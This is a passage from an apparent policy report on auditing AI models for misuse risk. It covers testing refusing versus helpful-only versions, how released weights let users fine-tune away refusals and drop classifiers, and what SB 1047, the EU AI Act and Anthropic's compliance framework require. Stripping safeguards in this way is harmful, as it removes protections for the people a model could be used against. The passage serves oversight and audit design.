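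Once the weights are public, the difference between the refusing and helpful-only versions mostly disappears, because people who download them can leave out the external classifiers and fine-tune away the refusals. The helpful-only version is then close to what some users will soon make for themselves, so the decision to release the weights should be based on its score. Results for the refusing version show how the model behaves for people who haven't tried to change it. That matters for ordinary users, but the refusals hardly limit a determined misuser.

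If the model lacks the knowledge, both scores are low and the formula gives a protection value near zero, even though the model is safe on that subject. An auditor should therefore report both scores, not only the difference between them.

### Rules on versions and access

Companies have mostly decided for themselves which version to give auditors. In a 2025 review of the law, Bowen and colleagues found little that required testing a model both with and without its safeguards. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care against serious harm, but it didn't explicitly call for both tests. The European Union's AI Act doesn't require them either, but leaves such details to a code of practice, whose second draft called for developers to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations.

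A company required to compare the two versions could do so entirely with its own staff, without giving both to an outsider. Article 92 of the AI Act goes further by letting public authorities evaluate a general-purpose model through its programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code where necessary. Bowen and colleagues want governments to have explicit access to versions without safeguards, under strict security and confidentiality. Where publishing the results would be dangerous, they propose that companies state publicly at least whether the model crossed a set threshold, and give the details to a government institute, which would publish a summary.

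Under Anthropic's compliance framework, which sets out how the company meets the European code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, outside evaluators test versions of a model with and without harmlessness training. The company's description would allow it to give one evaluator both versions and another only one. Receiving only the version that refuses makes it much harder for an auditor to judge whether the model could do harm without its safeguards, and auditors should state which version their findings concern.

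Requiring developers to give auditors the least restricted version of the model would work well for refusal training and external classifiers. It would help less with unlearning, where the auditor also needs permission to fine-tune the released model. It would not help with filtering, where the auditor needs records of what the developer removed from the training data.
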